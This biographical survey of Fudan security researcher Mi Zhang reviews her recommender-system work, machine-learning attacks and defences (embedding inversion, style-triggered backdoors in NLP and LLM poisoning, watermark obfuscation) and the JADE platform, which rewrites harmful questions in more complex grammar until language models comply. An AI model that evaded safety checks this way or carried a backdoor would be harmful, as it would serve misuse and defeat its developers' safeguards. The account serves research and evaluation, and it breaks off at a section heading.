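# Mi Zhang (张谧): from recommender systems and machine-learning security to testing the safety of language models

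## Who is Mi Zhang, and how did she come to Fudan's security lab?

Mi Zhang (张谧) is a computer scientist who works on the security of artificial intelligence. She is a professor and doctoral supervisor at Fudan University in Shanghai, where she heads Whitzard-AI (白泽智能), a team within the university's System Software and Security Lab. The team's best-documented project is JADE, a platform for testing whether large language models (LLMs) give harmful answers. LLMs are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Before turning to this subject, Zhang spent about ten years from 2008 mostly studying recommender systems, the software that picks films or products for a user from records of past choices.

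Min Yang, who leads the laboratory, lists his interests on his homepage as the security of AI systems, operating systems and mobile devices, along with cybercrime and finding software vulnerabilities. According to *论文发表*, the Chinese-language publication page of the laboratory (系统软件与安全实验室), it has published 72 papers at the four leading security conferences and 13 at AI conferences and journals, so it still focuses mainly on conventional computer security. The projects it advertises are more mixed, including a safety ranking of general-purpose LLMs, test questions based on national standards, and a tool that checks the small programs that run inside larger phone apps.

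These projects involve different kinds of work. Software security is the search for mistakes in code that people have written. *SyzDirect*, a 2023 paper from the laboratory, directs fuzzing at chosen parts of the Linux kernel. Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. Someone who finds a flaw this way can usually identify the faulty lines and fix them.

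Machine-learning security deals with weaknesses in what a model has learned, even though its code may be correct. An attacker might add doctored examples to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal, which leaves no faulty line of code to patch. In a safety evaluation of an LLM, the tester asks the model questions and measures how often its answers break a stated rule about harmful content. This can happen without a coding mistake or an attacker. The results depend on the rule because somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful, whereas anyone can see that a program has crashed.

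Zhang claims nearly 100 publications and over 10,000 citations on her English homepage, which does not break down the citation figure. The citation count is unusually hard to check because her name is common. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists seven researchers called Mi Zhang, including one at Ohio State University. The Fudan professor's dblp page, *Mi Zhang 0001*, had 64 entries in October 2024. Thirteen were preprints, some of which were also listed as finished papers.

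Her homepage also lists a second prize in natural science from the China Computer Federation, a technical achievement award from Huawei, and recognition from China's national vulnerability database for one of its most valuable reports. Zhang credits these to her research projects, several of which had funding from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu. Two papers from 2020 were nominated for awards, one as a distinguished paper at CCS, a major security conference, and the other in the youth category of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Her Chinese homepage also lists ten national invention patents from 2020 to 2022.

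### Education and posts

Very little is on record about Zhang's training. The education and employment sections of Fudan's staff page are empty. Her dblp entry lists University College Dublin as a former affiliation, but gives no dates, job title or degree. On her Chinese homepage, Zhang lists ten papers from 2008 to 2011 with Neil Hurley, a computer scientist in Dublin, which would fit either a doctorate or a research post there.

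Mi Zhang's degrees, the universities that awarded them and the dates are undocumented. A thesis record would settle these questions, but RecSysWiki's *List of recommender system dissertations* has none under her name. Volunteers maintain that list and it has large gaps, so her absence from it means little.

The Dublin author and the Fudan professor are clearly the same person, because the publication list (*论文成果*) on her Fudan University staff record includes four recommender papers from 2009 as well as security papers from 2020 and 2021. None of these sources gives the year she took up her post in Shanghai. In 2012 she published a paper with Hurley and two new co-authors, Wei Li and Xiangyang Xue, and by 2014 Xue was still a co-author but Hurley was not. She probably moved around 2012, but this is a guess based on co-authorship.

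The staff record lists her under two different departments. Its entry for *Enhancing diversity in Top-N recommendation* (2009) gives the School of Computer Science and Technology, while its entry for another of the Dublin papers, *Statistical modeling of diversity in top-N recommender systems*, gives the college for computing and AI where Yang is Executive Dean. Neither entry gives a date for the affiliation.

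### From web services to monotonous lists

Zhang's earliest papers were on web services, programs that offer a function to other programs over a network. She was first author of three in 2005, two of which are listed on her homepage. One presented a framework for managing supply chains. Another extended UDDI, a standard directory where businesses could look up web services. The third proposed a security model for web services. She therefore published on security before recommender systems, though a single paper is weak evidence of a lasting interest.

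By 2008 she was working with Hurley on a weakness in how people built and judged recommender systems. Researchers usually scored a system on accuracy, meaning how well it predicted what a user would choose. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2008) pointed out that the most accurate advice for a customer who likes Céline Dion may be to buy all her other albums. He thought any user could see why that is poor advice, and that researchers tended to ignore the diversity of recommendations because it is harder to measure.

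Zhang and Hurley addressed this problem in *Avoiding monotony*, a paper for the 2008 ACM conference on recommender systems. The paper mainly proposes scoring the list as a whole, because a system that ranks items one at a time and takes the top ten can't detect when all ten are alike.

A later survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts the idea into standard notation. Each candidate item $i$ has a predicted relevance $r_i$ for the user. Each pair of items has a similarity $s_{ij}$, which is zero or more. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if item $i$ goes on the list and 0 if it does not, and the weight $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much repetition costs. With these ingredients one can write the task of filling a list of $N$ items as

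$$\max_{z}\ \sum_i r_i z_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,z_i z_j \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i = N,\quad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The first sum increases with relevance. The second, which is subtracted, is the total similarity of all pairs on the list, since $z_i z_j$ equals 1 only when both items are chosen.

Suppose a system must recommend two of three films: a space adventure with relevance 0.9, its sequel with 0.8, and a courtroom drama with 0.7. The adventure and its sequel have a similarity of 0.9. The drama has a similarity of 0.1 to the adventure and 0.2 to the sequel.

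| Pair | Total relevance | Similarity | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure and sequel | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Adventure and drama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Sequel and drama | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

With no penalty, the system picks the adventure and its sequel. At a penalty weight of 0.5, it replaces the sequel with the drama, which lowers predicted relevance by 0.1 but makes the pair much more varied. The switch happens at a weight of 0.125, where the two pairs score the same.

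Three films make only three pairs, which anyone can check by hand. This isn't practical for real catalogues, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from a hundred. Ranking the items individually doesn't avoid the problem, because each item's worth depends on what else is on the list.

Zhang and Hurley therefore solved an easier version of the problem. They let each $z_i$ take values between 0 and 1 instead of requiring it to be exactly 0 or 1. This turned the task into a trust-region problem, which means finding the best value of a quadratic function within a fixed distance of a centre point. Mathematicians already had methods for such problems, and this one reduced to an eigenvalue problem, a standard computation on matrices. Zhang and Hurley then converted the resulting fractions back into yes-or-no choices. This approach doesn't guarantee the best possible list, because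 the best fractional answer may not convert into it.

They tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, against a standard algorithm that recommends items similar to those a user already likes. Their lists were both more diverse and more accurate. Accuracy may have improved even though the formula trades some predicted relevance, $r_i$, for variety, because a more varied list may include items that suit a taste the predictions underrated. The result shows an advantage over only one algorithm on one data set. The paper also introduced ItemNovelty, a measure for evaluating lists.

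The 2026 survey points to limits in the formula. Similarity between pairs is only one way to measure diversity. A single weight ignores differences between users, some of whom do want every Dion album. The relevance predictions also depend partly on which items a system has shown people before and in what position, and the formula doesn't account for either.

Within a month of the conference, Lemire wrote that he had been meaning to write a paper on measuring diversity and that Zhang and Hurley had now done a good job of it. *Recommending diversity* (2008), a post on the search blog The Noisy Channel, compared the trade-off in their paper with the familiar one in search engines between precision (how many of the results are relevant) and recall (how many of the relevant documents turn up).

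Zhang worked on the problem for several years. In 2009 she published four papers on modelling diversity statistically, evaluating it, increasing it, and finding novel items by dividing a user's profile into parts. The next year she and Hurley turned to niche products, which few customers buy and accuracy-driven systems tend to overlook. *Niche Product Retrieval in Top-N Recommendation* won the best paper award at the 2010 Web Intelligence conference. Their long 2011 journal article, *Novelty and Diversity in Top-N Recommendation*, covered both analysis and evaluation. Her later recommender papers dealt with users or items that had no history (2014), friend suggestions (2017), and the use of location data from social networks (2018).

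Two of the Dublin papers are about security as much as recommendation. *Spam User Detection*, which she and Hurley presented at an Irish AI conference in 2008, and *Statistical Attack Detection*, a 2009 paper with Hurley and Zunping Cheng, concern people who manipulate recommender systems. A seller can open fake accounts and have them rate a product highly, and the system, which learns from ratings, will then recommend it to real customers. This attack corrupts what the system learns without breaking any code. Machine-learning security studies the same kind of weakness, and in 2023 Zhang co-wrote a paper on defending a newer type of recommender against fake ratings.

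### Co-authors: Min Yang and Xudong Pan

Zhang worked with Min Yang, the head of the laboratory, before her time in Dublin. The earliest paper on her homepage, from 2006, is with Yang and is about predicting the effects of changes to a company's computer systems. Dblp also lists a 2004 paper by the two of them, on software for coordinating work across a network. Min Yang is a common name too, but a co-author, Dilin Mao, helps to identify him. Mao is on both papers, and also on a 2008 paper with Yang in the laboratory's (系统软件与安全实验室) publication list.

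The next paper by Zhang and Yang together in dblp, *Modeling Extreme Events in Time Series Prediction*, came thirteen years later, in 2019, and is about forecasting rather than security. Yang co-authored every paper dblp lists for Zhang in 2020, including work at three of the four leading security conferences. These records don't show when Zhang joined the laboratory or when Whitzard-AI was founded, but she began publishing with Yang again and turned to security within about a year.

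Xudong Pan first appears as Zhang's co-author in 2018, on two papers, one on the theory of image translation and one on location data. He soon became her most frequent co-author after Yang. Pan co-wrote 25 of the 34 journal and conference papers that dblp lists for Zhang from 2018 to October 2024, often as first author. Zhang's own position on author lists changed over the same years. Her homepage marks her as corresponding author, the person who answers for the work, on most of these papers, with someone else listed first. She is first author on only two dblp entries since 2018, a journal article on time series and the 2023 paper on JADE, which she wrote with Pan and Yang.

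Pan wrote four papers with Zhang in 2024 but is not an author of any of the eleven Zhang papers listed for 2025 and 2026. Zhang's two homepages name ten of these, and the eleventh is on the *Mi Zhang* page of IR Anthology, a bibliography of research on search and recommendation. Yang is an author of all but one of the eleven. Yang's homepage also lists two 2025 preprints written with Pan, one on deception by AI systems and one on self-replication. The author lists don't show why Pan is absent from Zhang's later papers.

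## What did she study in machine-learning security before turning to chatbots?

Around 2020, Zhang moved from making models more accurate to studying how they fail under attack. Her homepage lists three papers for 2018 and 2019, none of them about security. Three of the six papers listed for 2020 are about security, as are all six for 2022. The change was gradual, and three of her five papers in 2021 were still about forecasting and social networks.

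It is hard to tell how much of the 2020 security work was hers. Zhang is second author on two of the three papers, after Xudong Pan, and seventh of eight authors on the third. Her homepage lists her as corresponding author of all three, but the printed papers list only Min Yang in that role.

### Recovering private text from embeddings

A language model can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses in place of the text. Suppose a hospital hires a contractor to build a program that directs patients to the right department. The hospital could send embeddings of the patients' descriptions instead of the text, and might assume that the numbers reveal very little.

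In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on eight models: Google's Bert, Transformer-XL and XLNet, OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, Facebook's RoBERTa and XLM, and Baidu's Ernie 2.0. A standard decoder recovered almost nothing useful from the embeddings, so the team asked narrower questions with few possible answers, such as whether a text contains the word "ankle". An attacker can collect sentences with known answers, run them through the same public model, and train a small classifier to predict the answer from the embedding. The attacker can then try the classifier on embeddings of text they have never seen.

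The team tried the attack on Chinese identity numbers, DNA sequences, airline reviews and medical descriptions. It recovered the full birth date from Transformer-XL embeddings of randomly generated identity numbers 49% of the time, but from RoBERTa embeddings only 6% of the time. A random guess would almost never get the date right. With GPT-2 embeddings of 20-letter DNA sequences, the attack identified the letter at a given position 62% of the time on average, and 98% of the time at the easiest position.

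The medical test used 120,000 descriptions and ten words for parts of the body. The attack on Bert was 99.8% accurate when it had some similar medical text to learn from, and 74.8% accurate when it had only restaurant reviews. The paper's abstract describes the second result as inferring the precise site of a disease. This overstates the result, because each test was a yes-or-no question about whether a description contained one particular word. Half the descriptions did, so guessing would score 50%.

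Real records would be less balanced. If one description in 100 mentions an ankle, and the attack is 75% accurate whether or not the word is there, only about 3% of its "yes" answers would be right. At 99.8% accuracy, about 83% would be right. The more serious risk therefore comes from someone who already has similar text, as the hospital's contractor might.

Pan and colleagues found no satisfactory defence. Rounding the numbers, adding random noise, or training a second network to disguise the embeddings could each reduce the attack to guesswork, but only by making the embeddings much less useful. Removing the part of an embedding that encodes a particular word did less damage, but it still cut accuracy at choosing a department by about 15%, and a defender would have to know which word the attacker wanted.

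A follow-up, *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models*, criticised the earlier keyword attack for considering only one sensitive word at a time. The privacy risk has probably grown since then. *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that attackers may use LLMs' greater abilities to reconstruct private information from embeddings.

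### Slowing the ageing of malware detectors

A malware detector learns from known malicious apps, so it gets worse as malware authors change their code. The security company Kaspersky reported in 2019 that one commercial detector's detection rate fell from almost 100% to below 80% in three months. Retraining a detector requires experts to label thousands of new samples. Xiaohan Zhang, Yuan Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to reduce this work, and described it in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware*. Mi Zhang is the seventh author of this paper, which earned the award nomination at CCS.

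The team noticed that new versions of malware often do the same thing through different system functions. XLoader, which steals personal and banking information, first sent the data by an ordinary web request. A later version used a plain network connection, and another used an encrypted one. A detector that treats these functions as unrelated may miss the newer versions.

Android's official documentation shows that the functions are related, since all three need permission to use the internet and can produce the same type of error. The team's tool, APIGraph, collects such facts from the documentation. For one version of Android it found about 67,000 items, mostly functions, and 121,000 relations between them. It assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each item and each type of relation, and adjusts the vectors to make

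$$\lVert l_h + l_r - l_t \rVert^2$$

as small as possible for every fact. Here $l_h$ might be the vector for a function, $l_r$ the vector for the relation "uses permission", and $l_t$ the vector for internet permission. Any function with the same relation to the same permission is pulled towards the same point, $l_t - l_r$, so similar functions end up close together. APIGraph then sorts the functions into 2,000 groups, and the detector looks at which groups an app uses instead of which individual functions.

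The team tested APIGraph with four existing detectors on 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2012, then tested it on later apps month by month. Whenever its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell below 0.8, they added newly labelled samples to its training data until the score reached 0.9.

| Detector | Samples to label without APIGraph | Samples to label with APIGraph | Saving |
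|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 22,411 | 14,999 | 33% |
| DroidEvolver | 20,767 | 12,913 | 38% |
| Drebin | 167,005 | 6,173 | 96% |
| Drebin-DL | 28,408 | 9,292 | 67% |

The reduction for Drebin is so large partly because it needed far more labels than the other detectors to begin with. In a separate test without retraining, APIGraph raised the detectors' average scores over the following year by 9% to 20%.

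These are good results, but the malware was old and its developers weren't trying to get around APIGraph. Someone who knew about the tool might do the same job with functions from other groups. APIGraph also doesn't address apps that hide their code from analysis.

Mi Zhang was second author of the follow-up, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), which extended the method to Windows and tested five detectors on nearly 340,000 samples. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) report that Windows detectors based on sequences of system functions still lose much of their ability to detect malware over time. Their work starts from a similar observation, that malware keeps its purpose while its code changes.

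### Training when most machines are unreliable

Developers often train a model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, uses its own data to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. A central server usually averages the gradients, but a single bad worker can ruin the average. If nine workers send the number 1 and a tenth sends −19, the average is −1 and the server changes the parameters in the wrong direction.

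Earlier defences replaced the average with something like a median, which outliers affect much less. These methods break down once half the workers are hostile, because the false updates are then no longer outliers. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian's GAAvernor*, proposed a defence for this harder case. The server gives each worker $i$ a trust weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and updates the model's parameters $\theta$ by

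$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \alpha_i V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the worker's gradient and $\eta$ (eta) is the size of the step. The server then checks whether the model's error has fallen on a small set of examples of its own, often fewer than ten. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, it learns to give more weight to workers whose updates help. This means that hostile workers can't win simply by outnumbering the honest ones.

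The team tested the method on handwritten digits, photographs of objects, Yelp reviews and healthcare records, with 10 or 50 workers. When half the workers on the Yelp task sent random noise, accuracy stayed above 80%, compared with 84.5% without an attack. The older defences did no better than guessing. On the digits task with 35 hostile workers out of 50, GAAvernor identified 99.9% of them, while a median-based method found 57%. GAAvernor made training modestly slower, with 100 rounds on digits taking 8.1 seconds, compared with 6.3 for plain averaging.

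The team also tried cleverer attacks than random noise. Some hostile workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 rounds. Others knew what kind of data the server used for its checks and designed their updates accordingly. In one test that combined this knowledge with deceptive changes of behaviour, accuracy was about 82% on Yelp and 65% on healthcare. Pan and colleagues describe both as close to normal, though the healthcare figure is about 8 percentage points below the 73.1% they report without an attack.

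The defence depends heavily on the server's small set of examples. An attacker who knew exactly which examples the set contained could gain the server's full trust. In some systems, privacy rules may stop the server from having suitable examples. The defence also needs at least one honest worker, though the server can run one itself.

This kind of training was still difficult to defend two years later. Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) note in *MixTailor* that attackers can defeat well-known defences by tailoring their updates to the method in use. This is a general point about the field, not a test of GAAvernor.

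### Backdoors, ownership marks and laser sensors

Pan and colleagues also warned that GAAvernor might miss attacks that affect only a few chosen inputs, because these barely change overall accuracy. Backdoors can work this way, and they became one of Zhang's main subjects. In 2022 she was second author, after Pan, of *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, which uses a style of writing as the trigger. Earlier backdoors often relied on an unusual word, which a defender can search for, but a style is spread across a whole sentence.

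*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a content filter that learns to pass abusive text whenever it is written formally. It applies the same idea to LLMs, using African American Vernacular English as a trigger for biased answers. Style triggers are still hard to defend against. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes a similar attack that uses biblical or poetic style, and reports a success rate of over 90%.

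Zhang's work on ownership marks has aged less well. Companies can hide a pattern in a neural network's parameters to prove later that a copy is theirs. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), whose printed version names both Zhang and Yang as corresponding authors, showed that adding dummy neurons could make these marks unreadable without harming the network's performance. All nine marking schemes tested failed.

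Jiang, Yu and colleagues have since reversed the damage (*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, 2026). The marks were still in the network, but the dummy neurons had changed the order of the parameters, so the check read the wrong positions. Their method finds and removes the redundant neurons, then restores a layout that the check can read. It recovered the marks in every test, but the tests were on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, rather than on LLMs. Zhang has also worked on the owners' side of this problem, with papers in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on identifying copied networks by their behaviour.

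The laser-sensor paper, *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), presents a defence against attacks on lidar. Self-driving cars use this sensor to measure distances with laser pulses and represent their surroundings as a cloud of points. An attacker can add false points that make the car's software detect a vehicle where there is none. Real objects return fewer points the further away they are, and forged ones often break this pattern. The defence checks whether small parts of each detected object fit the pattern.

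Under most of the attacks tested, the defence removed at least 70% of the forged cars, while the best earlier method removed less than 30%. This is a large improvement, but a car that still brakes for some forged vehicles isn't safe. The team tested the defence on a public data set and on data from a real drive, and ran it in simulation inside Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Qifan Xiao and Pan share first authorship, and Zhang is the corresponding author, according to her homepage.

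### What carried over to language models

The habit of testing a system against someone who wants it to fail carried over most directly to her work on chatbots. In the GAAvernor paper, the team had to consider attackers who knew how the defence worked and would adapt to it, as well as random errors. Chatbots raise a similar issue, because a user can reword a harmful question that the chatbot refused when it was asked plainly.

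The earlier work also relied on generating inputs automatically. For the embedding study, the team generated thousands of identity numbers and swapped keywords in and out of sentences, which gave them examples with known answers. JADE applies the same general approach to test questions.

The 2022 paper on writing style is probably the closest link to JADE. Hiding a trigger in a style requires automatically rewriting sentences so that they keep their meaning and read naturally. JADE's variations have to meet much the same conditions, since a model's failure on garbled text would be little evidence of how it responds to real users. JADE's measures of naturalness appear to come from the style paper.

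## How does JADE test language models, and how far can its results be trusted?

JADE applies fuzzing to language, varying the wording of a harmful question until a language model answers it. Zhang, Pan and Yang (2023) allow the question's grammar to become more complex but require its meaning to stay the same. If a model refuses a request in plain words and then agrees to the same request in a more complex sentence, its refusal depended on the wording.

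JADE is based on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that a limited set of rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. In this theory, a sentence has a tree structure, splitting into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally single words. Some rules add phrases to the tree, and others rearrange existing ones. Native speakers wrote JADE's rules, and software applies them.

The paper illustrates the idea with a harmless sentence about the price of oil. In a simple version, someone could write "Oil prices rose" or "What happened to the price of oil was that it rose". Both sentences mean the same thing, but the second has a larger and deeper tree.

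Whitzard-AI's *JADE* page contrasts natural questions with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts that people wrap around a harmful question to trick a model. The team argues that templates add irrelevant material or garbled characters, so developers can learn to recognise and block them. A natural question is harder to filter out and closer to what a real user might type.

JADE is closer to jailbreaking than this suggests. The introduction to a 2024 journal issue on large-model safety, *亦正亦邪大模型*, groups it with jailbreak attacks that search automatically for prompts that work. That seems fair, since JADE also keeps trying until a model fails. It differs mainly in that its prompts read like ordinary language.

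### From a seed question to a score

Each test starts with a seed question written by an experienced tester or a specialist in a relevant field. The questions cover four categories of harm: crime, infringement of people's rights, bias, and "core values", meaning the official values that Chinese law expects online content to uphold. The team took the categories from Chinese regulation but did not name a particular rule. The most likely source is the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The national standard on the subject, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, dates from April 2025, too late to be the source.

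The choice of categories affects what a score means. A foreign developer may not regard everything that breaks a Chinese rule as harmful. The team also excluded hallucination, where a model presents invented information as fact, so an answer doesn't count as unsafe just for being wrong.

JADE then applies its rules to the seed question and sends the resulting variants to a model. If the model refuses or gives a harmless answer, JADE makes the question's grammar more complex and tries again.

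Reading every answer by hand would take too long, so a second language model judges them. It follows written instructions, which the team improves through active learning. People label the answers whose judgments are least certain, and the team uses those labels to revise the instructions. This needs fewer labels than checking answers at random, because labeling an answer the model already judges correctly does little to improve the instructions.

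For the final results, three annotators voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and the majority decided. This matters because JADE searches for wording that makes the judge report a failure, and with enough variants it will sometimes find a harmless answer that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. Human readers can remove these false alarms.

Three readers are also more reliable than one. If each misjudges about 10% of the answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. The improvement is smaller when the rule is vague, because the readers may all make the same mistake.

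### The September 2023 tests

The team tested 18 models in three groups, with a separate set of questions for each group. The unsafe generation rate is the share of questions that a model answered with unsafe content.

| Group | Models | Seed questions | Average unsafe rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Chinese | ChatGLM, ChatGLM2, InternLM, Ziya, Baichuan, BELLE, MOSS, ChatYuan2 | 200 | 74.13% | 49% and 93.5% |
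| Commercial Chinese | Doubao, Wenxin Yiyan, ChatGLM, SenseChat, Baichuan, ABAB | 50 | 77.5% | 56% and 90% |
| Commercial English | ChatGPT, Claude, PaLM2, LLaMA2 | 80 | 74.38% | 35% and 91.25% |

Newer models replaced all of these long ago, so the figures don't apply to the chatbots people use now. The figures are still useful for judging the method.

The three groups can't be ranked by their averages, because each group answered different questions. ChatGLM and Baichuan each appear in both Chinese groups, but for the same reason the results don't show whether the commercial version was safer than the open one. The commercial Chinese set also has only 50 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by two percentage points.

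That group's average also has an arithmetical problem. If six models each answered 50 questions, there were 300 answers, and 77.5% of 300 is 232.5, which isn't a whole number. Either the figure is wrong or the models didn't all answer the same number of questions. The discrepancy is probably too small to matter.

### What the averages measure

The JADE team kept questions that had already made at least one model fail, so the average failure rates apply to a set of questions chosen for being difficult. They don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, just as finding 70 ways to crash a program with a fuzzer doesn't show how often the program crashes.

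Testing models only on questions that one of them has already failed can greatly raise the measured unsafe rate. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions and each give 100 unsafe answers, a rate of 10%. A tester then keeps only the 100 questions that A answered unsafely, and finds that B also answered 60 of them unsafely. On this set, A's unsafe rate is 100% and B's is 60%. The average has risen from 10% to 80%, though neither model has become less safe.

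A's score in this example is entirely a result of the selection, but B's score contains some information. If the two models' failures were unrelated, B would have failed only about 10 of the 100 questions. It failed 60, so the models share a weakness.

JADE's real results are good evidence that models share weaknesses. Whitzard-AI reports that all eight open Chinese models failed on 30% of the questions written for that group. If each model had failed independently at the average rate of about 74%, all eight would have failed on only about 9% of the questions. The models may have had similar training data, or some questions may have covered subjects that none of the developers had handled well. Either way, a question that one model fails is worth trying on another.

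It is less clear how much the rewriting contributed. This depends on how often the original seed questions produced unsafe answers, and Zhang and colleagues give that rate as 10% in one place and about 20% in another. The rate increased more than sevenfold if it started at 10%, but slightly less than fourfold if it started at 20%. The project page uses the higher figure. It also calls the seeds "originally benign", which is misleading, because it elsewhere describes a seed as a question with unsafe intention. The seeds were harmful requests that the models usually refused.

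Even with an agreed starting rate, the comparison would favour JADE. It compares the seed questions with variants that the team kept because they succeeded. A fairer test would use every variant JADE produced, including those that failed.

### Does grammar explain the failures?

Zhang and her co-authors attribute their results to the limits of safety training, which can cover only some of the unlimited number of sentence structures that human language allows. They conclude that most models can't recognise the same harmful intention in all its possible forms.

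The first part is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Ordinary training also covers only a tiny fraction of possible sentences, and language models still understand new ones well. JADE relies on this ability, since a model has to understand an elaborate question to give a harmful answer to it. The explanation therefore also needs the claim that a model's refusals carry over to new wording less well than its understanding does.

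Other researchers had already made that claim. The journal's introduction describes work from Berkeley that attributes many safety failures to this mismatch and to conflicts between a model's goals. On this view, any unfamiliar wording might get past a guardrail, and complex grammar would be just one example, along with slang and unusual formats.

The 2023 paper doesn't test grammar separately from other possible causes. One of these is the number of attempts. Language models often give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $k$ attempts is

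$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 10% probability of giving an unsafe answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts is about 65%. A tester could therefore "break" the model fairly often just by repeating the same question. Repetition could account for part of the increase, but it probably can't explain all of JADE's results, because a chance failure on one model wouldn't usually recur on seven others.

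Another possible cause is added content. "Oil prices rose because of a shortage" has a more complex structure than "Oil prices rose", but it also contains new information. Some of the variants in the paper's appendix also add content. If a model answers one of these variants after refusing the original question, the extra details may have made the request seem more acceptable. Length alone might also cause failures.

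A controlled experiment could separate these causes. The tester would write several versions of each seed question, varying the complexity of the grammar but keeping the length, content and number of attempts the same. If the complex versions produced clearly more unsafe answers, that would support the Chomskyan explanation. The existing results support the weaker conclusion that automatic rewriting in fairly natural language could get past the guardrails of many models in 2023. A developer could act on that without settling the linguistic question.

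### From a method to a fixed set of questions

The team uses the same reasoning about unlimited sentences to argue against static benchmarks, which are fixed lists of test questions. A list can contain only a limited number of phrasings, so a model may pass every question and still fail when someone words one differently. Developers can also train their models on a published list. A system that keeps producing new questions should stay useful for longer.

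However, most outsiders use a fixed list of questions. *JADE-DB* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2024), published in a Chinese computing journal, presents these questions as a general benchmark. It divides them into basic, advanced and dangerous levels by linguistic complexity, and covers more than 30 topics within the four categories of harm. The number of questions is slightly uncertain, since the English abstract refers to thousands and the Chinese abstract gives a total of over a thousand. The main results are for the same three groups of models as in 2023.

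Only part of this material is public. SourcePulse's *jade-db*, a third-party summary of the project's online repository, lists three Chinese question files and one in English. According to the summary, the public files leave out politically sensitive questions because of regulations, and those questions are available only by emailing Zhang. The project page offers samples of the sets for open Chinese and commercial English models, but not of the set for commercial Chinese models. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the published averages, and the highest of the three is the hardest to check. A score on the public files is also a weaker measure of how a model handles core values, the category where political questions would mostly belong.

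Later releases took JADE beyond testing chatbots:

- JADE 3.0 deals with safety alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend.
- JADE 4.0 has a system look up safety regulations before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
- JADE 5.0 tests the safety of programs that generate images from text.

Besides testing models, JADE provides alignment data that developers can use to teach a model which answer to prefer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *MSEED*, describe how the team produces this data. The team collects a high-risk question and a model's unsuitable answer, has a model work out what was wrong with the answer, and then revises it to comply with the relevant regulations. Each finished example contains the question, the bad answer and a better one.

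Training on JADE's examples could make models safer, but it also makes their test results harder to interpret. A model may then do well on JADE's test because it has learned to refuse that type of question. A tester would need questions from another source to find out whether the model has learned anything more general.

### Use and criticism by other researchers

Wang and Sun say JADE has high-quality data on serious risks but is too small and too narrow for detailed safety training. They had a reason to stress these faults, since they were presenting their own data set, which has 11,348 training examples and 2,852 test questions across 31 types of risk. Their complaint about size is reasonable, but the one about coverage is weaker if it extends to the test questions, because JADE-DB has 30-odd topics, close to their own 31. They also give JADE no credit in their comparison table for classifying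 its questions, although the journal version sorts them into categories and topics.

By 2026 the questions had become too easy, which was a more serious problem. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), a report on a language model designed with safety in mind, includes JADE among 20 benchmarks. The five models it compares score between 98.37 and 99.97 on JADE. If these are percentages of safe answers, even the lowest-scoring model gave fewer than two unsafe answers per hundred questions. The September 2023 models had failed on about three-quarters of the questions in their sets.

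The two results aren't directly comparable, because the questions and judges may have differed. Models have probably become much better at recognising these requests, and some may have seen the questions or similar ones in training. Either way, a test on which every model scores above 98 is of little use for comparing them, as one would expect from the team's own argument against fixed lists.

Rewording may still work against models with near-perfect scores. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that language models did well on standard safety benchmarks but much worse when testers tried to get around their guardrails. Even GPT-5.2, which had the most consistent results overall, became substantially less safe under attack. The finding supports JADE's basic premise with newer models and different tests, but it doesn't show that complex grammar is the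 reason for the decline.

*CSSBench* (2026) makes a similar case for Chinese. It points out that earlier Chinese benchmarks may overestimate safety because they ask harmful questions in their original form, whereas an attacker would disguise them. Its questions use disguises specific to Chinese, and it focuses on small models, which tend to be more vulnerable.

*CSSBench* also measures how often a model refuses harmless everyday questions. JADE's unsafe generation rate doesn't measure this, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score.

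## What has she worked on and argued for since JADE?

JADE finds failures in language models, and much of Zhang's later research is on preventing them. Two of her team's papers from 2025 present defences that work while a model is producing an image or an answer, without retraining it. Both defences use signals inside the model to detect when it is about to produce something harmful. Zhang is second author and co-corresponding author of both papers, sharing the latter role with Min Yang on one and Geng Hong on the other.

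### Keeping nudity out of generated images

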